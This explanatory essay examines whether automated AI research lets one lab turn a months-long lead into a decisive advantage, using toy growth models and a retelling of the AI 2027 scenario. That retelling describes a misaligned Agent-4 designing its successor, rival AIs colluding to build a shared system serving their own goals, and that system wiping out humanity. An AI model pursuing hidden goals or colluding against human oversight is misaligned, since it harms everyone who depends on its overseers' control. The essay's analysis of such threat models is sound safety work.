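# Whether Automated AI Research Turns a Small Lead into a Decisive One

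## What the claim says and where it came from

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own systems to help build the next ones. If that help becomes large enough, the company with the best AI will also have the fastest research, which will widen its lead, a process called lead amplification. Some researchers, forecasters and executives think this could turn a lead of only a few months into one that no rival could overcome. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination.

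Suppose one laboratory is three months ahead of another. In January the leader finishes a model that can do much of its researchers' work, and its research starts to run three times as fast as it would with people alone. (The factor of three is arbitrary and keeps the arithmetic easy.) The follower won't have such a model until April. Over those three months the leader makes nine months of ordinary progress and the follower makes three, so the gap grows from three months of ordinary progress to nine.

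In April, though, the follower has what the leader had in January, and it can automate its research too. If it also speeds up by a factor of three, the gap stays at nine months of ordinary progress, which the follower can now cover in three months. The capability gap (how much better the leader's AI is on a given day) has tripled, but the time lead (how long the follower takes to reach the leader's present level) has not changed. For a runaway, the leader's research must also have sped up again by April, and the follower must have failed to learn how to do the same.

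In full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI speeds AI research. A laboratory with capable AI makes progress faster than the same laboratory would with human researchers alone. The ratio between the two speeds is the research multiplier, which is three in the example above.
2. The speed-up feeds itself. Better AI finds better algorithms and training methods, these make better AI, and the cycle turns fast enough to outrun the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.
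3. Computing power does not cap it. Researchers test ideas by running them on chips, and a laboratory cannot get new chips at the pace at which its AI turns out new ideas. Progress has to accelerate all the same.
4. Followers cannot share it. They cannot buy the leader's research AI, copy its methods, hire away the people who know them or steal the model itself, or at least not soon enough to matter.
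5. The leader can turn the gap into power, whether military, economic or political.

Conclusion: a laboratory a few months ahead when automation takes hold can end up with an advantage that nobody else can answer.

People who reject the conclusion usually reject only one or two of the premises. If the speed-up does not lead to further speed-ups, the leader gets only the one-off jump in the example. If it does, but followers can share it, AI improves very fast for everybody. And a leader that keeps everything to itself might still gain little beyond an extraordinary research tool. Somebody who thinks each premise is 80 per cent likely, and treats them as independent, should give the conclusion about one chance in three. The premises aren't really independent, since an AI that could do all of a laboratory's research would probably also be good at getting more out of scarce chips, but somebody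 who is sure of one premise can still have considerable doubt about the conclusion.

### How a laboratory makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. To make one, a laboratory needs algorithms (the design of the network and the method for training it), data, a very large number of chips, and staff who know how to combine them. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, uses round numbers in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) to illustrate how using more chips improves a model: if a $1 million training run produces a model that solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million run might produce one that solves 40 per cent, and a $100 million run one that solves 60 per cent.

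A better algorithm lowers those prices. Amodei calls such a discovery a "compute multiplier". With a multiplier of two, the laboratory gets its 40 per cent for $5 million. He writes that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers, often of about 1.2, sometimes of about 2, and very occasionally of about 10. The companies still spend as much as before, or more, and train a smarter model.

The software feedback loop, in which better AI improves algorithms without new chips, would have to produce these multipliers faster. In 2020 Amodei's team estimated the yearly gain from algorithms at about 1.68-fold. Research at three times that pace would yield a gain of about 4.7-fold in a year (1.68 cubed).

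Finding a multiplier takes experiments, which also require chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek said the training run for its V3 model cost about $6 million. Amodei, citing press reports he could not confirm, put the company's stock at 50,000 chips, worth around $1 billion. Laboratories use the extra chips to develop the ideas behind a model, and sometimes to train larger models that need more than one try. The cost of the final run therefore leaves out most of what the research uses.

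*When AI Builds AI* (Helen Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop in July 2025 that brought together staff of frontier AI companies, officials, academics and forecasters. The report divides the human work in AI research between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write the code, watch runs for crashes, fix bugs, build simulated environments for training and collect data.

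The early gains from AI were in engineering. One employee of a frontier company told the workshop that he was using internal tools to generate around a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have built himself. A successful machine-learning researcher said that on well-chosen tasks a model did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Both anecdotes date from mid-2025 and concern tasks that suited the tools, so they show which work AI took over first but are weak evidence of how fast a whole laboratory works.

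Toner and colleagues rank the tasks of AI research by difficulty, with engineering as the easiest, followed by running experiments, having ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmark for ideas or strategy, and they warn that outsiders may see little data on either until shortly before full automation. OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Even such a system would not take over raising money, buying or renting hardware, or running data centers.

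Automating researchers could matter a lot, even though chips matter too, because top researchers are scarce. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the research non-profit Forethought guesses that only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations today. A laboratory with an AI as good as them could run thousands or millions of copies. But a million researchers sharing one data centre might not get much more done than a hundred, and Davidson regards limited computing power as the strongest objection to his view.

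### From Good's machine to the race between laboratories

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the feedback loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Good was writing about machines and humanity and did not ask what happens when two laboratories build such machines a few months apart, so his argument covers the second premise at most.

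The economist Robin Hanson made rivals the central question in late 2008, when he debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on their blogs. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange ("foom" is their word for very fast self-improvement). Hanson opened with an imaginary business plan for a firm named UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. The firm keeps the improvements to itself and uses each generation of tools to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

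Hanson's real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. This was an excellent start for a self-improving team, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. For instance, the lead grows when past wins make further wins easier, and shrinks when information leaks. He thought farming and industry spread their gains more widely than the earliest innovations in the history of life, mainly because information had come to leak more easily.

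Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added several of his own, including recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He used recursivity and cumulative advantage to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. He was willing to compare a self-improving AI only with the dawn of life, when the first self-copying molecule had no competition. Hanson replied that he saw no more cumulative advantage in AIs than in human teams with tools. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would jump without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 per cent, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

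Engelbart's failure is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's scenario now than it was in 2008. Engelbart's tools helped people think but did none of the research themselves, and an AI that runs its own experiments is much closer to what Yudkowsky meant. But his scenario is also dated, because the 2008 debate was about a small project with a hand-written program, while today's leaders are large companies with several close competitors and a constant need for chips.

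In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a faster transition from human-level to far superhuman AI makes it more likely that one project will finish the transition before the next has properly begun it. He thought such a project might gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, tried to reach the same conclusion without assuming a sudden jump. His August 2019 post, "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage", starts from a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that a power thirty years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could probably have beaten them all. If the world moved 10 to 100 times faster, the lead needed would shrink to between 0.3 and 3 years. He added that technology firms quite often have leads of that size, and that a company can keep secrets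 for a few years more easily than a whole economy can keep them for decades.

Kokotajlo later found a flaw in this argument himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong tailwind, which stands for research that everybody can read, supplies 90 per cent of the push, the lead in seconds shrinks a lot. He concluded that his central argument had failed, though he still thought that a company with 30 per cent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage.

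A reader of the review asked whether power might depend on the size of the gap rather than the time lead. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and granted that there was probably a better model that tied power to ideas. The distinction is important for the example of the two laboratories, where the gap tripled while the time lead stayed the same.

By 2023 Anthropic was making the claim to investors. It was trying to raise $300 million, and AIwire (2023), relaying a TechCrunch report, quotes its pitch that the companies that train the best models of 2025/26 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles." The quotation includes no explanation of how this would happen. The line before it is about automating large parts of the economy, so Anthropic may have had customers and revenue in mind as much as research. An older business theory was also circulating. VentureBeat's *As Anthropic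 seeks billions to take on OpenAI, industrial capture is nigh*, from the same week, repeats an internal email in which a Microsoft executive predicted that the first company with a product would win in the long run just because it had started first. A company raising money also has an obvious reason to tell investors that the race will soon be over, so the pitch is poor evidence that the claim is true, though it is good evidence that people at a leading laboratory found it worth making.

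Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the claim to countries rather than companies in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected automated researchers to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and he wanted the United States to be ahead of China when that happened.

Amodei's essay of January 2025 is also about countries. He wrote that if China cannot get millions of chips, then for a time only the United States and its allies will have AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything. He called it unclear whether such a world would last, but saw "at least the possibility" that this temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI can eventually help to make smarter AI. In his version, the lead comes from export controls, and rival companies could share it, since he expected several American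 companies to have the chips. This makes his claim much weaker than the one about a single laboratory.

### The main lines of disagreement

Critics dispute different parts of the argument. François Chollet, an AI researcher, holds that self-improvement meets fundamental constraints or diminishing returns. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, told Transformer that automating the research effort would not by itself bring enormous progress, because chips and energy are scarce. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton expects the need for real-world data to limit the speed of progress. Some critics apply Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If AI cannot do half of a job, then even doing the other half instantly only doubles the overall speed. Others expect progress to keep creating new kinds of work that only people can do. Hanson gives most weight to the fact that knowledge leaks.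 Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, agreed with Kokotajlo that a major power might pull ahead and win a war, but would not say the same of a company.

Evidence may not settle the disagreement between these camps in time. Toner and colleagues found that participants on both sides could explain away awkward results. Observers can interpret a model's trouble using a mouse and keyboard as a deep limit or as bad software that somebody will soon fix. When AI takes over more of the coding, they can conclude that progress is speeding up or that the easy tasks are running out.

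Opinion also divides by employer. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at frontier laboratories. The sample was not random, since the interviewers approached 182 people and recruited some of the 25 through their own contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees. The split also does not show who is right, because researchers inside the laboratories use tools that the academics have not seen but work for companies whose valuations depend on the idea of explosive growth.

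## How a lead of a few months can become a large capability gap

The "gap" between two AI developers can refer to the difference in their capabilities or to the leader's head start in time. The capability gap can grow a hundredfold while the follower stays exactly three months behind, and a rival three months behind can still compete. This distinction matters when assessing a common view, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sums up, that once AI systems do the research, the gap between the leading developer and the rest "could only grow over time", faster and faster, until even a small lead became insurmountable.

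### The same path, three months late

In the example of the two laboratories, the time lead stayed at three months because the follower sped up just as the leader had. However fast capabilities grow, the lead stays the same as long as the follower repeats each of the leader's steps exactly three months later.

The capability gap is the distance the leader covered in the last three months, since that is the stretch the follower still has ahead of it. A convenient unit is the year of normal progress, the advance that human researchers without AI help would make in one year. A laboratory with a research multiplier of 10 makes ten of these in a calendar year. So:

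capability gap (in years of normal progress) = research multiplier × time lead (in years)

Three months is 0.25 years, so the gap is 0.25 years of normal progress at a multiplier of 1, 2.5 years at 10, and 12.5 years at 50. If the multiplier changes during the three months, the formula uses its average. A steady rise from 10 to 20 averages 15, which gives a gap of 15 × 0.25, or 3.75 years. These multipliers are arbitrary and only illustrate the formula.

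Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used the same multiplication to compare an AI race with the Industrial Revolution. He imagined a leader whose advantage has shrunk to six months while progress is very fast, and judged this to be like a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. But his starting assumption of 10 to 100 times the industrial pace makes six months equivalent to 5 to 50 years. The larger range requires a pace of 30 to 300 times. The extra factor of three may come from innovation still speeding up at that point in his scenario.

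A leader that is 12.5 years of normal progress ahead may well be safer on any given day than one that is 0.25 years ahead, because its AI is so much better than the follower's. But the larger gap does not give the leader any more time. If the leader stopped work, a follower on the same path would draw level after three months in both cases, because it would cover the 12.5 years at 50 times the normal pace.

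### Letting capability set its own speed

So far the multiplier has simply been a number put in by hand. It can also come out of the growth process, if better AI makes for faster (or slower) improvement. Recent models of self-improving AI often start from an equation that does this, as Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains. With A for capability, it is:

dA/dt = cA^(1+k)

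The left side is the speed at which capability grows, and c scales that speed. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, cA^k, so k determines how that rate changes as the AI gets better. With k = 0.2, every doubling of capability raises the growth rate by about 15 per cent. With k = 0, the rate stays constant and capability grows exponentially, like money at a fixed rate of interest. With k = −0.2, every doubling lowers the rate by about 13 per cent, because the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the AI's ability to find them.

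If k is positive, the doublings speed up so much that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Forethought retells an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next half a year, and so on. Capability then becomes infinite at the end of year four. The model's blow-up date is the moment when capability becomes infinite.

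When k = 0.2, capability in the equation is proportional to 1/s⁵, where s is the number of months left until a laboratory's blow-up date. If a follower is on the same curve but three months behind, it has s + 3 months left when the leader has s, so the leader's capability is ((s + 3)/s)⁵ times the follower's.

When k = 0, the ratio stays constant at the factor by which the leader's capability grows in three months. When k = −0.2, capability grows as the fifth power of the time since the start, so the ratio is the leader's running time divided by the follower's, all raised to the fifth power.

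| k | Moment | Calculation | Leader's capability divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Leader 46 months from blow-up | (49/46)⁵ | 1.37 |
| 0.2 | Leader 12 months from blow-up | (15/12)⁵ | about 3 |
| 0.2 | Leader 3 months from blow-up | (6/3)⁵ | 32 |
| 0.2 | Leader 1 month from blow-up | (4/1)⁵ | 1,024 |
| 0, doubling every 6 months | Any time | 2^(3/6) | 1.41 |
| −0.2 | Follower at month 24, leader at month 27 | (27/24)⁵ | 1.8 |
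| −0.2 | Follower at month 120, leader at month 123 | (123/120)⁵ | 1.13 |

The time lead is three months in every row. The figures illustrate the equation and are not forecasts. Forethought considers the widening gap in the upper rows one of the dangers of self-improving AI, because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. It is an open question whether k is above zero for real AI research. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) estimates about a 50 per cent chance that software improvements alone would keep accelerating.

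The table measures the lead as a ratio, and measuring it as a difference can change the answer. In the toy model of *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a project makes progress in proportion to the number of ideas it has access to, which is the k = 0 case. Suppose the leader has 141 ideas and the follower 100, and both totals double every six months. A year later they have 564 and 400. The leader is still ahead by a factor of 1.41, but its lead has grown from 41 ideas to 164. Even with k = −0.2, the difference in A keeps growing. It is about 500 times larger in the last row of the table than in the row above, although the ratio has fallen almost to 1.

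There is also no agreed scale for measuring the gap. Forethought's 2026 paper gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating for chess players. But Elo is logarithmic, and the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of winning. Two observers using different scales can therefore disagree about whether the gap between two laboratories is widening without either being wrong, so a claim that the leader is "pulling away" needs to specify the scale.

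### Where the blow-up stops

The 1,024 figure is not a realistic estimate. In the model, capability doubles about every four days one month before the blow-up date. But AI improves in steps, because people or AIs have to design, train and test each new system before it can start work on the next one. Forethought calls the time each step takes the generation time. A laboratory with a generation time of several weeks could double its capability every four days only if each new system were many times better than the last.

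The paper also proves that if the generation time has a lower limit, capability cannot become infinite by any date, however large the improvement in each round, because only a finite number of rounds fit before that date. Forethought considers it highly unlikely that laboratories could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. It also expects the equation to stop fitting reality before the blow-up date, for instance because capability nears some practical ceiling.

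This removes the infinity but leaves much of the widening. Growth with a fixed generation time can still be faster than exponential, in which case a follower one generation behind trails by a larger factor each round. Capability growth with a definite end can also produce a wide gap. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A capability index rises from 0 to 1 over that period. At full speed this takes 18 months, but the index needs about 15 of them to reach 0.5 and only about three more to reach 1.

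Suppose a follower is three months behind the leader on Gan's curve. When the leader is three months into the climb, the follower trails by about 0.04 on the index. When the leader finishes, the follower is about halfway up and trails by about 0.5. The gap has grown roughly twelvefold, although the time lead is still three months and the curve stays finite. Gan takes the climb's assumed length of 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the example shows only that a finite model can produce this widening gap.

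### What takes the follower off the leader's path

All of this assumes that the follower does the same things, only later. Real laboratories have different budgets, learn from each other and sometimes stop, and any of these can change the time lead itself.

A leader with more money and chips can lengthen its lead. Suppose the follower starts three months behind and doubles its capability every six months, while the leader buys more computing power and doubles every five. After a year, the follower needs 5.4 months to reach the leader's current level, and after two years it needs 7.8. This can happen even if the AI does no research, though a better model might help indirectly if it brings in more customers and the leader spends the revenue on chips. The research organisation RAND models competition between blocs in this way, with separate measures for how advanced their AI is, how widely they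 have deployed it, and how much hardware and capital they have accumulated. In its model, the blocs converge under some conditions, and the gaps grow irreversibly under others.

The leader may also get more research out of its AI than the follower gets out of an equally good one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) simulates AI development with different strengths of feedback from better AI to faster research. In one run, AI reaches a threshold for broad competence after 12.9 years and a much higher threshold after 24.7. With twice the feedback strength, it reaches them after 8.4 and 11.1 years. If two laboratories followed those curves from the same starting point, the time lead would be 4.5 years at the lower threshold and nearly 14 at the higher. Burtsev had no data for setting the feedback strengths and chose them to produce contrasting outcomes. Still, the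 strong version of the runaway claim requires this kind of divergence, in which the follower falls further behind in time as well as in capability.

Spillovers, meaning any passage of knowledge, staff, tools or model weights from leader to follower, limit how far the capability gap grows. Kokotajlo points out in a review that if everyone innovates ten times faster, a lead of a given number of years takes ten times as many secret ideas. If a leader's secrets are worth three months of normal progress, and both laboratories share everything else and work at ten times the normal pace, the follower can rediscover the secrets in about nine days. The time lead has then shrunk from three months to nine days, although the capability gap has not changed.

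This is why Kokotajlo was pessimistic about his original argument. He thought that if the leader produces only a small fraction of general progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff (his sped-up Industrial Revolution) would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead in the twentieth century. The same-path calculation avoids this problem by assuming that the leader's exclusive knowledge grows in step with the pace of research, but whether it would depends on how much of that knowledge leaks.

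In Burtsev's simulations, the gap between laboratories that share little widens gradually as each one's internal feedback compounds. When laboratories share a lot, each one's improvements raise the productivity of the others, and the group can accelerate even though no member could have done so alone. In his illustrative scenarios, the open group takes 2.8 years to get from the lower threshold to the higher and the closed laboratories take 6.1, so progress can be fast even when the lead is small.

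A plateau closes the capability gap altogether. Forethought's 2025 note treats accelerating growth as one part of an S-shaped curve, which steepens, slows and then flattens. A follower three months behind will have the same AI as the leader three months after the leader reaches the flat part. On a ratio scale, the gap is widest where the curve is steepest, so a leader that wanted to exploit it would have to act around then. But the ceiling Burtsev describes is tied to a particular research paradigm, and a new architecture or theory could raise it. If the leader found one before the follower caught up, its AI could start improving again.

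A pause uses up the time lead. If the leader stops, a follower three months behind on the same path catches up in exactly three months. Gan gets a longer time by assuming a follower that depends heavily on the leader. This follower starts six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. That flow dries up as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If it had as much computing power as the leader and did not need the leader's knowledge, it would take only 4.4 months. That is less than six because computing power has grown since the leader covered the same ground.

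The leader can also lose its lead by slowing down. In one of Gan's examples, the leader uses only 0.5 per cent of its computing power to improve capability, and the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

In Gan's model, if leader and follower both pause, the capability gap stays the same but the time the follower would need to close it shrinks, because the stock of chips keeps growing. A follower that secretly restarted would catch up in 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year, and 5.7 months after two years. Gan concludes that the visible gap is a poor measure of the time available to respond. The exact figures depend on assumed inputs, but the catch-up time would shrink with any growth in usable computing power while capability stands still.

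AI progress also may not follow a single path. A reader of Kokotajlo's review suggested that AI consists of many capabilities, each with its own early, easy gains, and that competitors would not all pursue the same ones. One laboratory might be six months ahead at writing code and two months behind at designing experiments. A single A cannot represent this, and the runaway argument depends on the lead in the skills that speed up AI research.

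### What a lag in months can reveal

An outsider who wants to know whether the leader's AI is widening its lead will probably start with the number of months between comparable models. This mostly measures what Gan calls the calendar lag, the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. The time lead is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, which nobody knows for certain until the follower gets there. On a shared path the two are equal. In the example where the leader doubles every five months and the follower every six, the calendar lag after a year is 4.5 months and the time lead is 5.4, so the calendar lag understates how far ahead the leader is.

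Even a perfect measurement of the lag would not settle the main question. A lag that has stayed at three months for two years is consistent with every row of the table, including the ones where the leader's AI becomes 32 or 1,024 times as capable as the follower's. If the lag grows, the cause may be that the leader bought more chips. The lag could also shrink while AI greatly speeds up the leader's research, if the leader's discoveries leak to the follower even faster.

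Comparing the two AIs on the same day helps, but perhaps not early enough. With k = 0.2 and 46 months to go before the blow-up date, capability takes about six months to double and the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.37. Under steady exponential growth with the same doubling time, the factor is 1.41. No existing benchmark could be expected to distinguish 1.37 from 1.41, even though in the first case an explosion is less than four years away.

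The speed of progress is also an unreliable sign of whether a laboratory's improvements are reinforcing one another. Burtsev points out that a laboratory can advance rapidly without such reinforcement because it has many chips and researchers, and that a self-reinforcing process can at first look like ordinary acceleration. Telling the two apart would require estimating, over several development cycles, how much each improvement in AI raises research productivity and how much harder the next improvement has become.

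## How the lead works in the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) turns the claim into a story. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month until the company's AI is far better than any human at every mental task. The group intended the story as a forecast and drew on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In November 2025 the group added a note saying that 2027 had been its single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), and that its median estimates were somewhat later.

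### A lead built on research AI

At the end of 2025, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind. They include several American companies and DeepCent, a fictional stand-in for China's best laboratory. OpenBrain decides to make its next model, Agent-1, especially good at AI research because it expects to progress faster as it automates more of its own research.

In AI 2027, Agent-1 gives OpenBrain a research multiplier of 1.5 by early 2026, meaning that algorithmic progress is 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI help. Algorithms supply about half of all AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which automated research does not speed up. So when the multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, AI as a whole improves only about five times faster than normal.

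DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026. Public releases suggested a shorter gap when Kokotajlo and colleagues were writing, since DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025, only a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1. But they reasoned that OpenAI had probably had a model as good as R1 for a few months before it launched o1.

China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power at this point, and its government starts to pool the country's researchers and chips under DeepCent. China's algorithms still fall behind because its researchers have weaker AI to help them, which is an example of lead amplification. China responds by stealing the better AI.

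A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. Chinese spies have been passing on OpenBrain's algorithmic ideas for years, but the weights fill several terabytes on a guarded server, and China's leaders expect to get away with stealing them only once. They decide against taking Agent-1 and wait for a better model, at the risk that security will improve in the meantime. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. The thieves use an insider's credentials to copy about 4 per cent of the model from each of some 25 servers, and finish in under two hours.

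The theft closes DeepCent's gap with OpenBrain only briefly. DeepCent first has to get Agent-2 running efficiently on its own chips, and by March OpenBrain has used its copies of Agent-2 to build Agent-3.

### Two months behind

Agent-3 automates coding. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. The multiplier is only 4, because coding is just one part of research and each additional coder adds less. It rises to 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September, when a new model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human.

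The table shows DeepCent's position at the points where the story gives figures. A dash means the story gives no number. In October 2027, the story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

| Date in the story | DeepCent's lag | Research multiplier, OpenBrain and DeepCent | Share of world AI computing power, OpenBrain and DeepCent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 6 months | 1.5 (early 2026) and – | – and just under 6% |
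| August 2027 | 2 months | 25 and 10 | 20% and 10% |
| November 2027, race | 3 months | – | – |
| December 2027, slowdown | none | – | 50% and 10% |
| February 2028, slowdown | "close behind" | 200 and 150 | 50% and 10% |

Between mid-2026 and August 2027, DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain falls from six months to two, thanks to the stolen model and to a spy who describes the design of Agent-3. But the capability gap grows. At a multiplier of 1.5, the six-month lag is worth 0.75 years of normal algorithmic progress. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 to 25 between June and August 2027. If it rises steadily, it averages 17.5, and the two-month lag is worth 2.9 years of normal progress, nearly four times as much.

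DeepCent's multiplier in August is 10, the same as OpenBrain's in June. So at this stage, the scenario closely matches the simple case in which a follower takes the same path as the leader a fixed time later.

OpenBrain's lead over its American rivals does not grow much either. In July 2027 the rivals release models that approach the automated coder OpenBrain had in January, so they are a little over six months behind, within the original range of three to nine months. They see themselves becoming less competitive and lobby for rules that would slow OpenBrain down, but the president is already on OpenBrain's side.

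A two-month lead frightens both governments because of what the leader might do with it. American officials wonder whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead in cyberwarfare could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". They draw up a plan to transfer other companies' data centres to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry. They also ask the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres.

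Chinese officials reason the same way from the weaker side. They expect today's small difference in AI to become a critical military gap, and new American export restrictions make it harder for them to catch up. Some want to try another theft, while others want to move against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC produces more than 80 per cent of American AI chips. China also tries to interest American diplomats in an arms control treaty, without success. Nobody in the story has yet tested these fears, but the officials act on them because waiting for proof might mean losing.

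### Holding the lead or spending it

In September OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. The team wants to stop using it. The main argument against stopping is that DeepCent is two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide, and Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote an ending for each decision.

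In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which OpenBrain is using by November. DeepCent has lost its last spy, has half of OpenBrain's computing power and is three months behind. If OpenBrain's multiplier averages 50 over those three months, the gap equals 12.5 years of normal progress. China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees.

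OpenBrain has superintelligence in December 2027, but the United States never defeats China. DeepCent has a mildly superhuman AI by early 2028, and both countries quickly build new weapons. In 2029 they make peace and agree to replace their AIs with a shared successor. The two AIs have designed this successor to serve their own goals, and in 2030 it wipes out humanity. So the largest lead in the scenario does not give OpenBrain or its government a decisive strategic advantage. The AIs gain that advantage over humans, and the leading AI chooses to bargain with its Chinese rival rather than fight it.

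In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, and OpenBrain soon shuts Agent-4 down and replaces it with Safer-1, a model whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 multiplies the pace of research by only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. By December, OpenBrain and DeepCent have AIs of similar ability. OpenBrain's two-month lead has allowed roughly two months of caution, in line with the simple same-path calculation.

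The president then gives OpenBrain a second lead by using the Defense Production Act to close the AI projects of its five leading American rivals and sell it most of their computing power. OpenBrain now has five times as much computing power as DeepCent. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that brilliant human researchers could make up for a shortage of chips, but only until AIs did all the research on both sides. American cyberattacks also slow DeepCent, by about 25 per cent in December and 40 per cent in February. By then OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150.

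This second lead only weakly supports the idea that a laboratory can pull ahead by automating its research. Both sides have automated their research and start level, and OpenBrain gets ahead because its government gives it chips and sabotages its rival.

### The forecast behind the dates

The story's pace in 2027 comes from a separate calculation. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, start from the assumption that AI fully automates coding in March 2027 and ask how long it would then take to reach superintelligence with no increase in the computing power used for training. They divide the route into four milestones:

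- A superhuman coder does all the coding in AI research at 30 times the speed of the company's best coder. The company can run 30 copies for every human researcher it has, using 5 per cent of its computing power.
- A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for the whole job of the best human researcher, including the choice of experiments.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is far above the best human researcher. The distance from a superhuman AI researcher to this level is twice the distance from an automated version of the company's median researcher to a superhuman one.
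- An artificial superintelligence exceeds the best human professional in every mental task, by twice the margin between that person and the median professional.

For each milestone, the two forecasters estimate a research multiplier and how many years people would need to reach the next one with no help from AI and a fixed stock of chips. The brackets in the table show their 80 per cent intervals, the ranges they give an 80 per cent chance of containing the true value.

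| Milestone | Research multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone | Median date | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of 0 | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 |
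| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 |

The multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder is based on a list of ways nearly free coding would save computing power. For instance, a company could use all its chips for its most valuable project, because they would no longer sit idle while that team wrote code. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this contributes a factor of 1.5 to 3. They add further factors for smaller experiments, fewer wasted runs and more elaborate tests, and make a small reduction because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. The product is 5.8, which they lower to 5.

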